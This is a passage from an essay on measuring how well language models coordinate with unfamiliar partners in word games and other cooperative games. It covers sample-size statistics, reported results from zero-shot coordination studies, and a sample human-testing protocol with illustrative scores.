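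| Games, with 40 per cent won | 95 per cent interval |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 17% to 69% |
| 100 | 31% to 50% |
| 1,000 | 37% to 43% |

Suppose one model wins 50 per cent of its games in the long run and another wins 40 per cent. If each plays ten games, the better model finishes ahead 59 per cent of the time, the weaker one finishes ahead 25 per cent of the time, and they tie the rest of the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a tester needs about 385 games for each model. Ranking ten models involves 45 pairwise comparisons, and about two of those would look significant by chance even if all ten models were equally good.

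These figures assume that every game is independent, which is not true if one person plays several. Someone who misreads one clue from a model may well misread others. If m is the number of games per person and ρ is the correlation between the results of one person's games, the effective number of games is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 40 people playing ten games each and ρ at 0.2, the 400 games give about as much information as 143 independent ones. Adding people therefore helps more than lengthening sessions, although a test of learning also needs long sessions. Giving every model the same boards also helps, because then no model gets an easier set.

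### Do word games predict cooperation elsewhere?

A word game would be more valuable if it also predicted how well a model cooperates at other tasks. The strongest recent results on play with strangers come from games that don't use clue words.

Chirra and colleagues gave language models two hours to write a program for a cooperative game. They told each model to make its program work with partners that others had written independently. The model could run copies of the program together, look at the results and revise it. The finished program then played without the model's help. The table shows average scores, where higher is better. In the first three rows, the partners came from separate runs of the same method.

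| Game and partner | Best baseline | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overcooked V2, simple kitchen where players must form a convention during play | 6 | 172 | 155 |
| Yokai, nine cards, perfect memory | 4.8 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Hanabi, no conventions supplied | 24.4 | 19.5 | 19.4 |
| Hanabi with the Will-Hanabi bot, no conventions supplied | 5.6 | 14.9 | 12.1 |
| Hanabi with the Will-Hanabi bot, conventions supplied | – | 20.3 | 20.0 |

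In Overcooked V2 and Yokai, the models' programs beat every published method the researchers compared them with. In Hanabi, they did worse than those methods when paired with programs of their own kind, but much better with an unfamiliar bot. Programs from different companies' models also worked well together, and the most capable models generally did best. Memorised solutions probably don't explain these results, since GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the Overcooked V2 kitchens and the programs also did well in two new ones.

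None of these games involves open-ended word meaning. Overcooked players move around a kitchen and handle ingredients. Yokai players look at hidden cards and try to group them by colour. A Hanabi hint such as "these cards are red" has the same literal meaning for everyone, and any further meaning comes from a convention that someone can write down. The language model uses word meanings to read the rules and the H-group guide, but its finished program doesn't have to predict what a stranger associates with "river".

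General capability may also not be the whole explanation. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested models on much simpler games, with worse results. In one, a player sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light as a signal to a partner. The pair gains 10 points if the partner names the right animal and loses 10 if the partner names the wrong one. The players have not agreed what the light means, so it is safer to give up 5 points to let the partner see the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. Gemini 3 Pro instead used the light to mean "cat", while GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog". Each described its choice as the usual or natural one.

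A player who gives a bad clue makes a similar mistake, taking a personal association for an obvious one. Some models also played differently when the researchers changed "light on" and "light off" to "red light" and "blue light", or translated the game into German, even though the payoffs were the same.

Chirra and colleagues note that this work used older models, which had to write their programs in one go. But not all newer models improved. Hayler and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, when playing directly, chose the safe option far less often than GPT-5.2. But it wrote programs that did well with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked V2. So the chance to test and revise a strategy seems to matter, as well as the model.

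Better models could close much of the gap in word games. They should make fewer careless errors, such as missing a card on the board, and they may predict more accurately how different people use a word. They could also write a program that considers several types of partner and updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule. Claude Fable 5.1 already did something similar when it wrote alternative partners to test its program against.

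Practice with copies can't reveal associations that the copies don't have. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (Anwar, Pandian and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem with standard tests, which assume that all players know exactly the same game and know that the others know it. The researchers instead gave each player a slightly different, distorted version of the game, and only the pattern of distortion was common knowledge. Programs that trained on many such games coordinated well with new partners. Word associations are similar because each player has a private version of the links between words. The method would work for word games if a model had a realistic description of how people's versions vary, but association norms show this variation only in part.

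I would expect greater capability to help first with clues that suit most strangers, and less certainly with adapting to one of them. 

To test whether a word game predicts performance on other cooperative tasks, researchers would give the same models the game and several of those tasks, then compare the scores. General ability would probably raise all the scores, so the useful comparison is between models of similar general ability. The test would also need many models. With ten, an observed correlation of 0.6 between two tasks has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.89, which includes zero. Until someone runs such a test, good scores are evidence only about the skill each task uses, such as communicating through word associations in a word game or coordinating actions in Overcooked. Chirra and colleagues warn against reading their results as proof of safe or effective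 coordination with people.

### A sample protocol

This protocol tests one model with strangers. The model gives clues to 80 people and guesses for another 80, so that the results for each role are separate. Forty pairs of people play the same games for comparison.

1. Before recruiting anyone, the tester runs the model with copies, other models and any available human proxies, fixes the prompts, and registers the planned analysis.
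2. Each pair plays a picture game with ten abstract figures for five rounds. They write freely and see the right answer after every choice.
3. The same pair plays 12 new Codenames boards. Both players can see the full record of earlier turns, and clue givers privately note their targets.
4. The pair then plays 30 short test boards without feedback. If the model is the clue giver, ten of its clues draw on the record of this partner and ten on the record of another person. A simple similarity program supplies the other ten, and the order is random. If the model is the guesser, it answers the person's clues with one record or the other, and the similarity program again takes ten boards.
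5. People rate their partner, and only then learn whether it was a person or an AI.

Testing repair requires a separate set of games with scripted partners. In live play, a strong model makes fewer mistakes, but they may be harder to fix, so its recovery rate could look worse than a weak model's. A scripted guesser can make the same wrong guess for every model, such as picking SHIP for "pilot". To test guessers, a scripted clue giver follows a misunderstood clue with a plainer one.

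Each question gets its own score, the difference between a result and its control. The numbers here are made-up examples for a model that gives clues.

| Question | Result | Control | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did the pair form conventions? | The partner identifies 88% of figures from the last round's descriptions | Someone who played with a different partner identifies 70% from the same descriptions | 18 points |
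| Did the model learn about this partner? | The partner finds 66% of targets when the model has their own record | The partner finds 60% when the model has another person's record | 6 points |
| Did the model recover from a misunderstanding? | Its next clue recovers 55% of missed targets | Its next clue recovers 40% when the record leaves out the wrong guess | 15 points |

When a model is the guesser, a copy of it with another pair's record replaces the outsider in the first row. The results column matters as well as the convention score. If the partner and the outsider both identify 95 per cent of the figures, the score is zero even though the model described them clearly enough for an outsider.

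Adding the three scores together would hide which ability a model lacks and how uncertain each score is. If the partner-learning score varies between people with a standard deviation of 25 points, testing 80 people gives a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way, so a score of 6 is only just distinguishable from zero. When two models are tested on separate groups of 80, the margin for the difference between them is nearly 8 points, so a 5-point lead would not justify ranking one above the other.
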